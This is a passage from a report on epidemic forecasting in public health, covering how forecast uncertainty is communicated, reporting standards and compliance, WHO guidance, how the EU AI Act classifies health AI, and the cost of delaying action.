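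How officials interpret a forecast interval is equally uncertain. The nearest evidence comes from weather research. In experiments that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, volunteers played the manager of a road company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Those who saw the uncertainty of the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw a single temperature. Those who received both the uncertainty estimate and advice did best. The stakes were small, and officials under political pressure may behave differently.

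These results support telling a hospital that it has a 45% chance of running out of beds, because the hospital can compare that figure directly with its threshold. Agencies are often less specific. In its summary of 27 May 2026, the CDC wrote that influenza would "likely" account for 0% to 0.5% of emergency department visits two and a half weeks later, but did not say how probable "likely" was.

### Reporting standards and compliance

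Researchers have written three checklists that help an agency with these questions. Two of them are TRIPOD+AI, which replaced a 2015 standard in 2024, and PROBAST+AI, which updated the original PROBAST in 2025.

| Standard | Applies to | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIFORGE 2020 | Epidemic forecasts | 19 items | Full reporting |
| TRIPOD+AI | Models that predict outcomes for individual patients | 27 items | Full reporting |
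| PROBAST+AI | The same patient models | 16 questions on development, 18 on evaluation | Judging quality and risk of bias |

Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, explain how they chose the EPIFORGE reporting items. A committee of six drafted 20 items, and 46 modellers and users of models scored them from 1 to 10 in three rounds by email in late 2019. The panel kept items that averaged at least 8 and discussed those with middling scores at a meeting in January 2020. Under the final list, researchers should state whether they forecast in real time or on past data, compare the results with a benchmark, explain the uncertainty in plain language and time-stamp published forecasts.

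EPIFORGE covers only reporting, so a study can meet the standard and still mislead. ERA's researchers disclosed that they had tested it on later data, which is roughly what EPIFORGE requires. None of the standard's 19 items specifically requires researchers to report coverage by epidemic phase or the version of the data used.

Compliance with the patient-model standards is poor. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies. The studies that used conventional statistics met 38.1% of the applicable items in the 2015 TRIPOD standard, and those that used machine learning met 28.4% of the items in TRIPOD+AI. No study fully reported how it calculated its required sample size, although too little data was the most common fault in COVID-19 patient models.

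The machine-learning figure needs careful interpretation because all 53 studies were published between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed, and the scoring gave no credit for partly reported items. But the 2015 TRIPOD standard was already available, and only 16 of the studies reported following it.

Publishing a reporting standard does little on its own. In obstetrics, average adherence to TRIPOD was 43.9% in 2011–2015 and 46.7% in 2016–2020, according to *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*. Journals could do more, as only four of the 53 COVID-19 studies appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD to their authors.

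### WHO guidance and the EU AI Act

The World Health Organization's guidance is advisory, so WHO cannot penalise an agency that does not follow it. Its 2021 report on the ethics of AI for health covers disease surveillance as well as patient care, and its six principles include transparency, accountability and equity. A 2023 WHO publication on regulation advises developers to document a system's intended use and to validate it on independent data. An agency that adopted the safeguards above would follow much of this advice.

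The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment before sale, or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III.

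According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The European Commission's service desk says that a system that invites people to a cancer screening and checks their eligibility is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided that nobody uses its output to set priorities.

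| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Deciding who is eligible for a public health service | High-risk |
| Finding people who may need preventive care | Outside the eligibility category, with the proviso above |
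| Forecasting a region's hospital admissions | Apparently outside the high-risk class |
| Scanning news for outbreaks | Apparently outside the high-risk class |

Regional forecasts seem to fall outside the EU's high-risk category for AI systems because they estimate totals and make no decisions about individuals. The rules are therefore stricter for a tool that ranks patients in one emergency department than for a forecast that helps to close every school in a country. The boundary may still change, since the European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May.

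The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that this regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

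### The cost of delay

The case against heavy safeguards is that checks take time and epidemics grow quickly. If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by 3.4. Neil Ferguson told a British parliamentary committee in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have cut the country's death toll by at least half. That estimate also comes from a model, but acting early is far more effective in any epidemic that is growing exponentially. Legal duties can add to the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly postponed the problem.

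Haste weakened the reporting of research in 2020. *Following the science?* compared studies from the pandemic's first wave and found that COVID-19 studies met 71% of the relevant reporting guidelines on average, against 84% for other studies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0 to 27 points. The gap was only three points among randomised trials, so haste need not weaken reporting when a study has a settled method.

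Most of the safeguards need not slow a decision, because an agency can put an archive, a baseline, a submission format, a withdrawal rule and a named official in place before the next outbreak. A computer can score last week's forecast in minutes. Kraemer and colleagues expect AI to cut the running time of some epidemic models from weeks to hours, which would leave more time for checks. External validation is the main exception, because it requires outcomes that a new disease has not yet produced.

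An agency can act before a forecast has been validated. It can open beds, order supplies or expand testing because the possible harm from the outbreak is large and these steps are easy to reverse, and it can say openly that it is acting as a precaution. Measures that are more burdensome or harder to undo should require stronger evidence.

Skipping the checks can delay action, as in the bed-planning example. COVID-19 forecasts were usually too low while the epidemic was growing, so checking their past accuracy in those weeks would more often have been a reason to act sooner.
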